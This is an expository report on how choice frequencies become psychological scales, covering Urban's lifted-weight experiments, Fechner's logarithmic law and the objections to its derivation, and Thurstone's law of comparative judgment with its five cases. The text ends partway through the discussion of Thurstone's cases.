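# Measuring value by how often options are told apart: from Fechner, Thurstone and Luce to economics and reward models

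## Choice frequencies, thresholds and scales

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli, such as weights, lights and tones, to people's judgments of them. A balance measures the mass of a cylinder, but no instrument measures how heavy it feels to the person lifting it. Early psychophysicists therefore had people compare two similar stimuli many times, recorded how often each was judged greater, and converted these counts into distances on a scale. The more often people confuse two stimuli, the closer together they are on the scale.

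Three methods of converting choice frequencies into a scale became standard. Gustav Fechner, the German physicist whose 1860 book founded psychophysics, added up the smallest differences people can detect. In 1927, the American psychologist Louis L. Thurstone derived distances from a statistical model of how impressions vary. In 1959, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from a condition on the odds of choosing one option over another. Economists later used the same mathematics for utility, where people judge which option they prefer rather than which is heavier. AI developers now use it to fit reward models, which assign a number to each output of an AI system based on people's choices between outputs. But an assumption that was reasonable for judgments of weight may need a new defence when the judgment concerns value.

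### An experiment with lifted weights

Urban (1908), in *The Application of Statistical Methods to the Problems of Psychophysics*, described a typical comparison experiment from the psychology laboratory of the University of Pennsylvania. He poured melted paraffin into hollow brass cylinders of the same size and polish to bring each to its intended weight, within about a hundredth of a gram. Fourteen cylinders stood around the rim of a turntable, with seven 100-gram standards alternating with seven comparison weights from 84 to 108 grams. A screen hid the table from the participant, who lifted the cylinders one after another with the right hand, moving only the wrist. A metronome at 92 beats a minute set the pace for grasping, lifting and putting down each cylinder and withdrawing the hand. An operator then turned the table to bring up the next cylinder.

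After each pair the participant judged whether the second weight was heavier or lighter than the standard. Participants who felt no difference had to guess. The recorder marked these judgments as guesses but counted them with the rest. Five turns of the table gave five judgments on each comparison weight, and one of Urban's record sheets has these counts:

| Comparison weight | 84 g | 88 g | 92 g | 96 g | 100 g | 104 g | 108 g |
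|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heavier" judgments, out of 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Choice frequency | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice frequency is the share of trials in which the participant called the comparison weight heavier. In other experiments it is the share of judges who rank one item of a pair above the other. Confusion is inconsistency in judgments of the same pair, and it is greatest when the choice frequency is one half. On this sheet, the participant was least consistent when judging the 92-gram weight.

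One entry looks wrong because the participant called the 100-gram comparison weight heavier five times out of five, although it weighed the same as the standard. In *The Psychophysics of Movement*, their summary of an 1892 monograph, Cattell and Fullerton reported the same bias in nearly all their observers, to whom the second of two weights seemed heavier. The error ranged from 0.5 to 6.8 grams across observers. An experimenter can calculate such a constant error and correct for it, or present each pair in both orders.

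Even if the true probability of "heavier" were only 0.8, five judgments in a row would all be "heavier" by chance about a third of the time. Cattell and Fullerton wanted at least 100 trials, and more from unpractised observers.

They counted guesses too, because their observers were more often right than wrong even when they felt little or no confidence. Urban, who let participants attach a degree of confidence to each judgment, found that people could also be confident and wrong. One participant called the 108-gram weight both heavier and lighter than the standard within a single series, each time with more than ordinary confidence. Confidence is a poor guide to how well people discriminate, and the methods descended from this experiment mostly ignore it.

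### The psychometric function and the just-noticeable difference

If an experimenter collects several hundred judgments on each comparison weight and plots how often it was judged heavier than the standard against its weight, the points typically fall near a smooth S-shaped curve called the psychometric function. The curve is close to 0 for weights far lighter than the standard, climbs steeply through the region where people confuse the two, and levels off near 1 for much heavier weights. A comparison weight feels equal to the standard where the curve passes one half, and a steeper curve means that the person discriminates more finely. Murray and Link, in *Measuring Psychological Magnitudes*, credit Urban with bringing the function into psychophysics, at a rather late date.

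The smoothness of the curve counted against the older idea that two excitations produce distinguishable sensations only if they differ by more than a fixed ratio, the threshold. Peirce and Jastrow tested this idea in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). If it were true, people would guess at every difference below the threshold and be right about every difference above it, so the curve would be flat and then jump. Peirce and Jastrow instead found signs of sensation below the supposed threshold. Cristalli and Jackson (2023) explain in *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus* that this result favoured a statistical law of errors over a threshold.

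People detect a difference more often as it grows, but the increase is smooth, so no single point marks where the difference becomes noticeable. Psychologists therefore define the just-noticeable difference, or jnd, as the change in the stimulus that people detect at a chosen frequency, usually 75 per cent, which is halfway between guessing and certainty. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone called this value arbitrary and ruled out only 0 and 100 per cent.

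The measured threshold depends heavily on the criterion chosen. With weights of about 100 grams, Cattell and Fullerton's nine observers needed an average difference of 6.2 grams to be right three times in four. On a normal curve, they would have needed about 12 grams to be right 90 per cent of the time and about 21 grams to be right 99 per cent of the time. Their acuity is the same in all three cases. Under Weber's law, the jnd is a constant fraction of the stimulus, and Dzhafarov and Colonius point out that a suitable convention can make that fraction as small as one likes.

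Asking people directly for a difference that they can just perceive still relies on a convention, which each person sets privately. Cattell and Fullerton tried this by asking an observer to make an arm movement just longer than 500 millimetres. The average excess was 60.1 millimetres in one group of 100 trials and 21.5 in another, although the scatter of the movements hardly changed (9.8 against 8.9 millimetres). They added that the people who think they can perceive the smallest differences tend to be the worst observers.

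Thurstone (1927) observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that the just noticeable difference depends on people giving different answers about the same pair on different occasions. A perfectly consistent observer would produce only frequencies of 0 and 1, which would give the order of the stimuli but not the distances between them.

### Interval and ratio scales

A scale value is the number a method assigns to an item. How much that number means depends on which features of the scale are arbitrary.

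On an interval scale both the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so a change of scale preserves ratios of differences but not ratios of the values themselves. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example. The step from 10 to 30 degrees is twice the step from 10 to 20. In Fahrenheit, 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86, and the larger step is still twice the smaller. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since 68 is not twice 50.

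On a ratio scale, only the unit is arbitrary. For example, a mass of 200 grams is twice a mass of 100 grams, and the ratio is the same in ounces.

### Equally often noticed differences

Psychologists converted choice frequencies into distances using the rule that differences noticed equally often are equal, unless they are always or never noticed. If 75 per cent of judgments place b above a, and 75 per cent place c above b, then b lies midway between a and c.

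Later writers often credit the rule to Cattell and Fullerton. Their summary contains only part of it. They treat the difference that an observer judges correctly 75 per cent of the time as the best measure of discrimination, but they do not take the further step from a frequency to a distance in the mind. According to the summary, these experiments determine an error of observation, which is a physical quantity, and do not directly measure a mental one. Thurstone quotes Cattell making the same point. According to a footnote to the summary, Fullerton did not fully agree with the section containing this denial, so it may have been Cattell's view more than his.

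In *A Scale For Measuring the Merit Of English Writing*, Edward Thorndike, an educational psychologist at Columbia University, argued explicitly that two differences count as equal if experts judge them correctly equally often. He began with lengths that differ by a ten-thousandth of an inch, a difference so small that even experts misjudge some pairs. He then applied the argument to school compositions. Their merit has no unit like the gram or the inch, so he had to base the scale entirely on how often judges ranked one composition above another. Of 110 competent judges, 83 placed specimen 627 above specimen 570, and 82 placed specimen 570 above specimen 603. By this argument, the two differences in merit were approximately equal.

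In a sequel, *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale*, Thorndike converted the percentage of judges who preferred one composition to another into a difference in quality. His unit was the difference that 75 per cent of judges get right, and his conversions follow the normal curve. A preference of 56¼ per cent became 0.23 units, 65 per cent 0.57, and 70 per cent 0.78. He added such differences to place a weak high-school composition, a passage by Thackeray and one by Washington Irving on a single scale, with the Irving passage 4.22 units above the weak composition.

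The unit depended on the judges. Thorndike's 160 teachers had worked fast, and he thought that if they had read more carefully, 80 per cent might have noticed a difference that only 75 per cent did. That difference would then count as 1.25 units instead of 1. He expected all distances to grow in the same proportion, leaving their ratios unchanged.

Comparisons between compositions yield only differences, so Thorndike had to set the zero separately. He asked what piece of writing would only just have no merit, and chose a level near that of a near-gibberish sample. With this zero, the weak composition scored 4.0 and Irving 8.22, so he concluded that the worst high-school writing was nearly halfway to the best in the world. If the zero were three units higher, the same composition would be less than a fifth of the way up, with no change in the judgments. His comparisons support an interval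 scale, but "halfway" requires a ratio scale, which depends on his separate choice of zero.

The rule's exception, "unless always or never noticed", applies when a frequency is 0 or 1. On Urban's record sheet, the 96-gram and 108-gram weights both have a frequency of 1. Without the exception, the rule would place both at the same distance from the standard, although they differ by 12 grams. Once people stop making mistakes, a larger difference cannot raise the frequency. Cattell and Fullerton wrote that an experimenter who finds no mistakes has found a difference people can perceive, but has not measured discrimination.

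With a normal curve, the problem grows before that point. In 100 trials, a rise from 75 to 76 correct judgments lengthens the inferred distance by about 0.05 jnd, while a rise from 98 to 99 lengthens it by about 0.4 jnd. A rise from 99 to 100 makes the distance infinite, because the normal curve approaches 1 without reaching it. If a different curve reached 1 at some finite difference, every larger difference would give the same frequency, so a count of 100 would set only a lower limit on the distance. Experimenters therefore measure long distances in short steps, using intermediate items that people still confuse.

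### The general formula

The rule has a compact algebraic form. Let P(a,b) be the probability that a person judges a greater than b, and let u(a) and u(b) be the scale values of the two items. Then

P(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)).

Here F is the link function, an increasing function that converts a difference of scale values into a probability. If order of presentation has no effect, F(0) is one half, so two items with the same scale value win equally often. Because F is increasing, an experimenter can invert it to convert an observed frequency strictly between 0 and 1 into a difference of scale values. Adding the same constant to every scale value changes no probability, and neither does doubling every value while rescaling F to match. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as on any interval scale.

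The formula can be tested because the distance from a to c must equal the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. For example, Thorndike's counts of 83 and 82 votes out of 110 imply that about 100 of the judges should place specimen 627 above specimen 603 if F is the normal curve, and that all 110 should if F is a straight line. The first two counts fit either curve, but a count for this pair would help to decide between them.

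The formula rests on three assumptions, which the rest of this report traces from Fechner to reward models. The first is that the items lie along a single dimension. Each item gets one number, so majorities cannot judge a greater than b, b greater than c and c greater than a. Thurstone, in *Psychophysical Analysis*, required an attribute of which people can say "more" or "less", and noted that handwriting specimens ranked by general excellence would fall into a different order if ranked by legibility or letter size. Urban made weight the only difference to judge by using cylinders that looked alike, felt equally smooth and stood in the same room so that none would be warmer than another.

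Another assumption is that the probability depends only on the difference between the scale values. A gap of one unit must produce the same choice frequency near the bottom of the scale as near the top, whatever other items the experimenter includes.

The remaining assumption is that the same link function F applies to every pair. It fails if some items are harder to judge than others, because two gaps of equal size can then produce different frequencies. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, called the rule a "psychological commonplace" and showed that it holds only when all the items are equally ambiguous. He thought equal ambiguity was probably a safe assumption for lifted weights, whose cylinders are made to be alike, but unlikely to hold for English compositions.

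## How Fechner added up small discriminable differences

Fechner measured the smallest change a person can detect at each level of a stimulus, treated these changes as units of sensation, and added them up. He started from the absolute threshold, the weakest stimulus a person can feel at all. The first part of *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860) therefore presents a measure of sensitivity before a measure of sensation. The historian of psychology Edwin Boring describes the underlying idea as Fechner's conclusion that sensitivity can measure the magnitude of sensation.

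In Fechner's view, the difference between how heavy 100 grams and 200 grams feel is the number of barely detectable steps between them. To count the steps, he had to know how their size in grams changes as the weight grows. He also needed a reason to treat a step at 100 grams and a step at 200 grams as the same amount of sensation.

### Weber's law

The German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had people compare weights and lines, and found that their ability to tell two of them apart depended on the ratio between them. Fechner, his former student, named this finding Weber's law and gave it a formula:

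g(x) = kx.

Here x is the stimulus, g(x) is the jnd at x, and the constant k is the Weber fraction. If k is 0.04, a person needs 4 extra grams to notice a change at 100 grams and 8 extra grams at 200.

Weber's law is only approximate. The Weber fraction often varies, particularly for weak stimuli, as Algom explains in *The Weber–Fechner Law* (2021). The psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed a more general formula, in which the jnd is proportional to the stimulus intensity x raised to a power, typically between 0.5 and 1. For sound intensity, the power is about 0.8 to 0.9. At 0.9, the Weber fraction falls by about a fifth each time the intensity rises tenfold. Cattell and Fullerton had proposed a power of 0.5, so that the jnd grows with the square root of the stimulus.

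Even where Weber's law holds exactly, it does not measure sensation. Both x and g(x) are physical quantities, in grams for example, and the law doesn't determine whether the 4-gram step at 100 grams feels as large as the 8-gram step at 200. In the usual account of his reasoning, Fechner assumed that it does, and more generally that every jnd on a given scale is the same amount of sensation. This assumption is now known as Fechner's postulate, and the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens later attacked it.

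Fechner's conclusion that sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus depends on Weber's law and on his postulate that every jnd adds the same amount to the sensation. The Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman kept Weber's law but assumed that a jnd adds a constant percentage to the sensation, which makes sensation grow as a power of the stimulus. Choice frequencies that confirm Weber's law therefore cannot show which curve is correct.

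### The method of right and wrong cases

Fechner's method of right and wrong cases, an ancestor of Urban's experiment, measures sensitivity by how often a person correctly judges a stimulus b greater than a slightly smaller stimulus a. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, write Fechner's model of these counts as

P(b,a) = Φ[h(a)(b − a)].

Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. It equals one half when z is 0 and three quarters when z is about 0.674. The person's sensitivity at a is h(a), and a larger h makes the psychometric function steeper.

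Fechner took the normal curve from Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had used it to describe errors of measurement. He treated the person as an instrument whose readings of a magnitude *a* scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1/h(*a*). For example, if a person is right 75 per cent of the time about a 4-gram difference at 100 grams, then h(100) is 0.674 divided by 4, or about 0.17 per gram, so the readings have a standard deviation of about 6 grams.

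Fechner concluded from his own experiments with lifted weights that sensitivity is inversely proportional to the stimulus, so h(a) = K/a for some constant K. Doubling the weight halves the sensitivity. At 200 grams, the same person would judge a 4-gram difference correctly only 63 per cent of the time, and would need a difference of 8 grams to reach 75 per cent.

When h(a) = K/a, the probability of a correct judgment depends only on (b − a)/a, the percentage by which b exceeds a. This is Weber's law stated without the jnd. An experimenter can define the jnd by any frequency of correct judgments above one half. The jnd is then a fixed percentage of the stimulus, and the chosen frequency affects only what that percentage is.

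Fechner was less consistent when he defined the jnd directly. Dzhafarov and Colonius note that he defined it as the smallest difference a person always notices, which means noticing it with a frequency of 1. On his own normal curve, no finite difference reaches that frequency.

### Two derivations of the logarithmic law

Fechner's law states that the magnitude of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Textbooks usually derive it from Weber's law and Fechner's postulate. Dzhafarov and Colonius found two derivations in Fechner's *Elemente*, neither of which uses the just-noticeable difference. Both start from what they call the W-principle, which holds that how different two stimuli seem depends only on their physical ratio. The step from 100 to 200 grams then seems as large as the step from 200 to 400. Fechner also called this principle "Weber's law", which caused lasting confusion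 because Weber's law concerns which differences people can detect, not how large they seem.

The less familiar derivation solves a functional equation, an equation in which the unknown is a function. Let D(a,b) be the subjective distance between a and a larger stimulus b. Under the W-principle, D(a,b) = f(b/a) for some function f. Fechner also assumed that distances add, so that the distance from a to c is the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Together these assumptions give

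f(c/b) + f(b/a) = f(c/a).

The ratio c/a is the product of c/b and b/a, so f must turn multiplication into addition. For example, f(4) must be twice f(2), because quadrupling a weight is doubling it twice, and f(8) must be three times f(2). The same argument run backwards makes f(√2) half of f(2). Continuing in this way fixes f at every fractional power of 2. Because f can never be negative, it cannot jump about between those points, and the only solution is

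f(b/a) = K log(b/a)

for some positive constant K. Fechner knew this result from the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who had solved equations of this type about forty years earlier.

Fechner turned differences between sensations into values for the sensations themselves by setting sensation to zero at the absolute threshold x₀ and counting up from there. The scale value of a stimulus x is then u(x) = K log(x/x₀).

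The other derivation reaches the same formula with calculus. If the distance between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, then for a very small increase dx the distance is proportional to the proportional increase dx/x. Hence

du = K dx/x.

Adding up (integrating) these tiny increases from a to b gives K ln(b/a), where ln is the natural logarithm. Unlike the other derivation, this one also requires f to have a definite slope when the ratio is 1.

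The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had applied the same differential equation to money in 1738. He assumed that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, and concluded that the utility of wealth grows as its logarithm. He did not need Weber's law or any count of what people can tell apart. Fechner discussed Bernoulli's work but, as Algom reports, considered his own derivation more general because Bernoulli's applied only to utility.

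The textbook derivation also ends in an integral, but it begins with finite jnds. It takes the constant step in sensation c from Fechner's postulate and divides it by the physical step kx from Weber's law. Sensation therefore rises by c/(kx) for each extra gram. The derivation then treats the finite steps as if they were infinitely small and integrates, which gives

u(x) = (c/k) ln(x/x₀).

The curve has the same shape as before. The main dispute about Fechner's mathematics became whether a finite just noticeable difference (jnd) can be treated as an infinitely small step.

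### Counting jnds and integrating them

A calculation with weights shows how much the substitution matters. If the Weber fraction is 0.04, the first jnd above 100 grams is reached at 104 grams, the second at 108.16, and each later one multiplies the weight by 1.04 again. After 17 jnds the weight is 194.8 grams, and an eighteenth would take it past 200. Including the fractional jnd left over, the interval from 100 to 200 grams contains ln 2/ln 1.04, or about 17.7, jnds.

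Integration gives ln 2/0.04, or about 17.3. It comes out lower because it divides by the jnd at the current weight continuously, and the jnd is already growing before the person has completed a whole step. With a Weber fraction ten times smaller, the two methods nearly agree:

| Weber fraction | jnds from 100 g to 200 g, counted | jnds from 100 g to 200 g, integrated | Size of one counted jnd on the integrated scale |
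|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 0.981 |
| 0.004 | 173.6 | 173.3 | 0.998 |

Both rows can describe the same person. On Fechner's normal curve, someone whose jnd is 4 per cent if the jnd is defined as the difference that gives a choice frequency of 75 per cent has a jnd of 0.4 per cent if the defining frequency is about 52.7 per cent.

The absolute threshold does not affect this calculation, which concerns distances between sensations, but it does affect their ratios. With k at 0.04 and a threshold of 1 gram, 100 grams is 117.4 jnds above the threshold and 200 grams is 135.1, so the heavier weight would feel 1.15 times as heavy. With a threshold of 10 grams, the values are 58.7 and 76.4, and the ratio is 1.30. The difference between the two weights is 17.7 jnds in both cases. The choice of zero matters here, as it did for Thorndike's compositions.

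### Elsas's objection and Fechner's reply

In 1886 the physicist Elsas pointed out that the textbook derivation contradicts itself. It assumes that every jnd adds c to the sensation, but on the resulting curve a jnd adds (c/k) ln(1 + k), which is always less than c. When k is 0.04, this is 0.981c, the figure in the upper row of the table.

Fechner replied in 1887, the year he died. According to Dzhafarov and Colonius, he said that Weber's law and the differential equation can be related only if the Weber fraction is small enough. The table supports this, since the discrepancy falls from about 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent when the fraction falls from 0.04 to 0.004.

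Under Weber's law, each jnd comes out at 0.981 of the intended unit at every weight, whether 100 grams or 10,000. Correcting this discrepancy therefore changes the unit but not the ratios of distances. Elsas had found an error in the textbook derivation, but it doesn't affect an interval scale as long as Weber's law holds.

The same 1887 paper contains Fechner's general defence of mental measurement, translated in part as *My own viewpoint on mental measurement (1887)*. He argued that all measurement, physical or mental, consists of finding equal magnitudes and adding them. A person who can judge that two differences in brightness are equal in different parts of the scale has supplied the units. On this account, Weber's law is convenient but not essential. If it fails for some stimuli, the experimenter should replace it there with whatever relation is found by experiment.

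Fechner's evidence in this paper came mainly from differences much larger than a just noticeable difference (jnd). Astronomers had long sorted stars by eye into magnitude classes that seemed equally spaced in brightness. When they later measured the light, they found that the classes were separated by equal ratios of physical brightness, not equal differences. In a laboratory version, an observer adjusts a grey surface until it seems midway between a darker and a brighter one. Fechner thought these results alone would establish mental measurement, even for readers who doubted that jnds could be judged equal.

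This is evidence for the W-principle that does not depend on the mathematics Elsas criticised. But it comes from people's direct judgments of how large a difference seems, so it does not show that a count of confusions measures the same thing, which is what Fechner's summation of jnds requires.

Fechner also anticipated the objection that two equal differences might not combine into one that seems twice as large. He dismissed it by definition: a total made of two equal parts is what people mean by "twice as large". Yet he distinguished the difference a person perceives from the underlying difference between the two sensations, and his formulas for them tell against this answer. If v is the smallest ratio of stimuli that the person can notice, then

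underlying difference = k log(b/a)

perceived difference = k log(b/a) − k log v.

In these formulas k is a constant that sets the unit of sensation, not the Weber fraction. The underlying differences add up exactly, but the perceived differences don't, because each is smaller than the underlying difference by k log v. If v is 1.04 and brightness doubles twice, the perceived difference between the first and last stimuli is about 3 per cent larger than the sum of the perceived differences for each doubling. Fechner's scale is therefore made up of the underlying differences, which the person does not fully perceive.

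Fechner defended the existence of differences in sensation too small to notice with an example of two rulers, one 100 units long and the other 101. They look the same length when placed end to end, but one visibly sticks out when they are laid on top of each other. He inferred that comparing things in different places or at different times hides small differences that are really there. The experiment shows that people can miss a physical difference, but not that the two rulers produce different sensations of length when people see them apart.

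### Why integration fails without Weber's law

R. Duncan Luce and the psychologist Ward Edwards made a more damaging objection in 1958. They asked what happens when the jnd follows some rule other than Weber's law. In one of their cases, the jnd grows with the square of the stimulus:

g(x) = kx².

The textbook method assigns every jnd the same amount of sensation, c, and integrates c/(kx²). The result is u(x) = −c/(kx), plus a constant. To check it, take the difference between the scale values one jnd apart:

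u(x + kx²) − u(x) = c/(1 + kx).

This should equal c everywhere, but it shrinks as x grows. If k is 0.001, a jnd adds 0.91c to the sensation at 100 units of the stimulus but only 0.5c at 1,000 units. This contradicts the method's assumption that all jnds are equal, and no change of unit can fix it.

The effect on distances is large. Counting up twelve jnds from 100 units leads to about 1,966 units, but integration puts the two only 9.5 jnds apart. Integration also places every stimulus above 100, however strong, within 10 jnds of it, whereas the number of jnds reached by counting has no upper limit.

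The error depends on how quickly the jnd grows. On the integrated scale, a jnd falls short of c by a fraction roughly equal to half the increase in g(x) per unit of x. Under Weber's law that increase is always k, so the error is constant. The error is also constant if the jnd equals kx plus a constant, a common correction for weak stimuli. Under the square-root rule of Cattell and Fullerton, the error varies but can be small. If the jnd equals √x, the integrated jnd is 0.976c at 100 units and 0.998c at 10,000.

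Luce and Edwards replaced the integral with an equation for finite steps, known as Abel's equation after the mathematician Niels Henrik Abel:

u(x + g(x)) = u(x) + 1.

The equation requires each just noticeable difference (jnd) to add exactly one unit to the scale, whatever rule the jnd's size, g(x), follows. An experimenter can solve it with pencil and graph paper by starting at the threshold, measuring the jnd there, moving up by that amount, adding one to the scale value and repeating. Under Weber's law, the logarithm is a solution. As Algom emphasises, Luce and Edwards criticised a way of deriving Fechner's law, not the law itself.

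Abel's equation fixes the scale only at whole numbers of jnds. Between the threshold and the first jnd, the experimenter may draw any rising curve from 0 to 1, and the equation then repeats that curve in every later jnd. Under Weber's law, the logarithm is one solution, but a logarithm with a small ripple in each jnd is another. A single set of 75 per cent jnds cannot rule out the ripple. An experimenter can remove it by requiring the jnds to be equal at every choice frequency, including 60 and 90 per cent.

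### Adding up local sensitivity

Dzhafarov and Colonius deny that Fechner made the mistake he is charged with. If both of his derivations start from the W-principle, neither replaces a finite jnd with an infinitely small one. Fechner did invoke an obscure "expedient principle" at this point, which Luce and Edwards derided. Dzhafarov and Colonius read it as a clumsy statement of the fact that smooth curves are nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

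On this reading, just noticeable differences (jnds) enter the argument only afterwards. If Weber's law also holds, the W-principle implies that all jnds are subjectively equal, so the distance between two stimuli is approximately the number of jnds between them.

The defence shows that the two derivations contain no mathematical error, but the argument then depends on the W-principle. Choice frequencies can confirm Weber's law, but not that subjective distance depends on ratios. Dzhafarov and Colonius recognise this difficulty and ask why, if Weber's law failed, one should assume the W-principle rather than make subjective distance depend on the difference between the stimuli, or between their square roots.

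They find a more durable idea in Fechner's method of right and wrong cases. Sensitivity at x, the h(x) of his normal curve, is proportional to the slope of the psychometric function at the point where it passes one half. The slope exists for a curve of any smooth shape and requires no choice of 75 per cent or any other criterion. The distance between a and b is then the sum of the sensitivities along the way:

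D(a,b) = ∫ h(x) dx, taken from a to b.

If sensitivity is K/x, the integral gives a logarithm. For the person in the weights example, the integral from 100 to 200 grams is 11.7 standard deviations, or 17.3 jnds after dividing by 0.674. If sensitivity falls more slowly, as 1/x raised to a power between 0 and 1, the integral gives a power function. Fechner considered this possibility in 1877.

Luce and Edwards's objection does not apply to this integral, because the integral does not require finite jnds to be equal. When the jnd is kx², sensitivity is proportional to 1/x², and integrating it gives a distance on which finite jnds are unequal. Luce and Edwards showed that an experimenter cannot in general integrate and also keep 75 per cent jnds as equal units, but Dzhafarov and Colonius show that Fechner's method does not need those units.

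Their claim about the two derivations is based on specific passages in the *Elemente*. They acknowledge that it is more interpretive to call summed sensitivity Fechner's main idea, and that some passages suggest he did treat jnds as equal units.

In practice the slope is harder to measure than a 75 per cent jnd. If the true frequency is 52.7 per cent, an experimenter needs about 1,400 judgments for the expected result to lie two standard errors above one half. Experimenters therefore use larger differences and infer the slope from a fitted curve, which again requires them to assume something about the curve's shape.

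### Fechner's problem

By the 1960s, most psychophysicists thought that Fechner's mathematics was flawed, and Luce and others replaced his procedure with a new question. Given all the choice frequencies for pairs of stimuli, is there a scale u and a link function F that fit the general formula

P(b,a) = F(u(b) − u(a))?

This became known as Fechner's problem. It extends the demand for equal jnds to every choice frequency at once.

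Fechner's own model has a solution. When h(a) = K/a, the probability of a correct judgment depends only on the ratio b/a. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the logarithms of b and a, so the scale is logarithmic. But the link function is not the normal curve, because Fechner applied that curve to differences in grams rather than in sensation.

The mathematician Johann Pfanzagl noticed in 1962 that if Fechner's problem has a solution with a link function that is smooth at zero, the scale must be the one obtained by adding up local sensitivity. The converse fails because an experimenter can add up sensitivities even when no single link function fits the data.

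For an example, suppose that

P(b,a) = Φ[(b − a)/√(a + b)].

The local sensitivity is proportional to 1/√x, so the summed scale is proportional to √x. On this scale, 4 is as far from 1 as 121 is from 100, because the square roots differ by 1 in both cases. But a person would judge the first pair correctly 91.0 per cent of the time and the second 92.1 per cent. A link function gives only one probability for each distance, so it cannot fit both pairs. Since the summed scale is the only candidate, Fechner's problem has no solution here.

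A summed scale measures distance by how well people can tell nearby stimuli apart, but by itself it does not predict how often they will confuse two stimuli that are far apart. A solution to Fechner's problem is stronger because it does predict this, and experimenters can test the prediction on pairs they did not use to build the scale.

Fechner's sum also requires a stimulus that the experimenter can vary in very small steps, such as a weight, a light or a tone. Helmholtz and Schrödinger extended the method to colours, which vary along three dimensions, by adding up small differences along paths through colour space. Thorndike's compositions were separate items with no such path between them, so there is no slope to integrate. Psychologists instead need a link function for the finite differences between such items.

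## How Thurstone turned proportions into distances

Thurstone derived a link function for separate items by modeling how a person's impression of the same item varies from moment to moment. Fechner's normal curve described errors on the physical scale, in grams. Thurstone placed the curve on the psychological scale, so his method needs no physical measurement and applies to handwriting as well as to weights. He set out the model in several papers in 1927, and later, in *The Measurement of Value*, he judged one of them, *Psychophysical Analysis*, to be his best contribution to psychology.

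### Impressions that vary

When a person looks at a specimen of handwriting, some process in them registers a momentary impression of how good it seems. Thurstone called this a discriminal process. He chose a neutral name because the method works the same way whether the process is mental or physiological.

The same specimen can produce different impressions. These scatter around the most common one, whose position is the specimen's scale value. If the impressions follow a normal curve, the scale value is also their average. Their standard deviation is the specimen's discriminal dispersion, which is large when the specimen is ambiguous. Thurstone's example of an ambiguous specimen was beautiful but unusual handwriting, perhaps in a foreign language or in German script.

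In a comparison, each of the two specimens produces an impression, and the person chooses the specimen with the higher one. If the better specimen makes an unusually poor impression when the other makes an unusually good one, the person chooses wrongly, and may do so with confidence. In this model, a person who makes a mistake is accurately reporting which impression was higher, rather than guessing.

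The model also resolves Fechner's paradox. A person may notice no difference between a first and a second weight, or between the second and a third, yet notice one between the first and the third. This seems paradoxical because two things equal to the same thing should equal each other. Thurstone replied in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that two weights can give equal impressions on one occasion even though their scale values, which are averages over many occasions, differ.

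### The law of comparative judgment

Let S1 and S2 be the scale values of two items, and σ1 and σ2 their dispersions. Let r be the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgment, which is positive if both tend to be higher than usual at the same time. Subtract the second impression from the first on every trial. These differences have an average of S1 − S2 and a standard deviation of

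√(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2).

When the two impressions are uncorrelated, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, because variation in either one changes the difference. A positive correlation makes this variance smaller, because the impressions tend to rise and fall together and some of their variation cancels out in the difference.

If the impressions follow normal curves, and follow them jointly, their difference does too. The person chooses item 1 whenever the difference is positive, so the choice frequency is

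P(1,2) = Φ[(S1 − S2)/√(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)],

where Φ is again the area under the standard normal curve. To go from a frequency to a distance, an experimenter looks up its normal deviate x12, the value at which Φ equals the frequency. A frequency of .50 has a deviate of 0, .69 a deviate of about 0.50, and .84 a deviate of about 0.99. Frequencies below one half have negative deviates. The equation then becomes

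S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2),

which *A Law of Comparative Judgment* presents as the basic equation for every scale built from comparisons.

The same frequency can therefore correspond to different distances, depending on the correlation r. If both dispersions are 1 and a person prefers item 1 in 84 per cent of trials, the items are 0.99 units apart when r is 0.5, 1.41 when r is 0, and 1.72 when r is −0.5.

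### Five cases

Each pair of items gives one choice frequency and so one equation, which makes n(n − 1)/2 equations for n items. If every pair had its own correlation, each equation would add an unknown, and there would always be more unknowns than equations. All five cases in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* therefore assume the same correlation for every pair.

| Case | Assumptions | Unknowns for n items | Unknowns for 5 items (10 equations) |
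|---|---|---|---|
| I | One observer, who judges each pair many times; one correlation for all pairs | 2n − 1 | 9 |
| II | As Case I, but with many judges, whose impressions of each item also form a normal curve | 2n − 1 | 9 |
| III | As Case I or II, with zero correlation | 2n − 2 | 8 |
| IV | As Case III, with dispersions that differ only moderately | 2n − 2 | 8 |
| V | As Case III, with equal dispersions | n − 1 | 4 |

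In Case I every item has a scale value and a dispersion. One item's scale value is set to zero and its dispersion to one. With five items, that leaves nine unknowns (four scale values, four dispersions and the correlation r) and ten equations, one for each pair. Four items would leave seven unknowns and only six equations, so Case I needs at least five items.

Even with enough equations, it may be impossible to solve for every unknown. If all the dispersions happen to equal σ, the square root in the law becomes σ√(2(1 − r)) for every pair. The correlation r then changes only the unit of the scale, so it cannot be estimated from any number of judgments.

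Case III assumes that the correlation is zero. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* describes two influences that could make it differ from zero. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast can make it negative, because an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. Thurstone thought contrast was slight for complex items such as handwriting, and for any items close enough together to be confused. These arguments do not address the generous mood, but if it correlates all pairs equally and the dispersions are equal, it only changes the unit of the scale.

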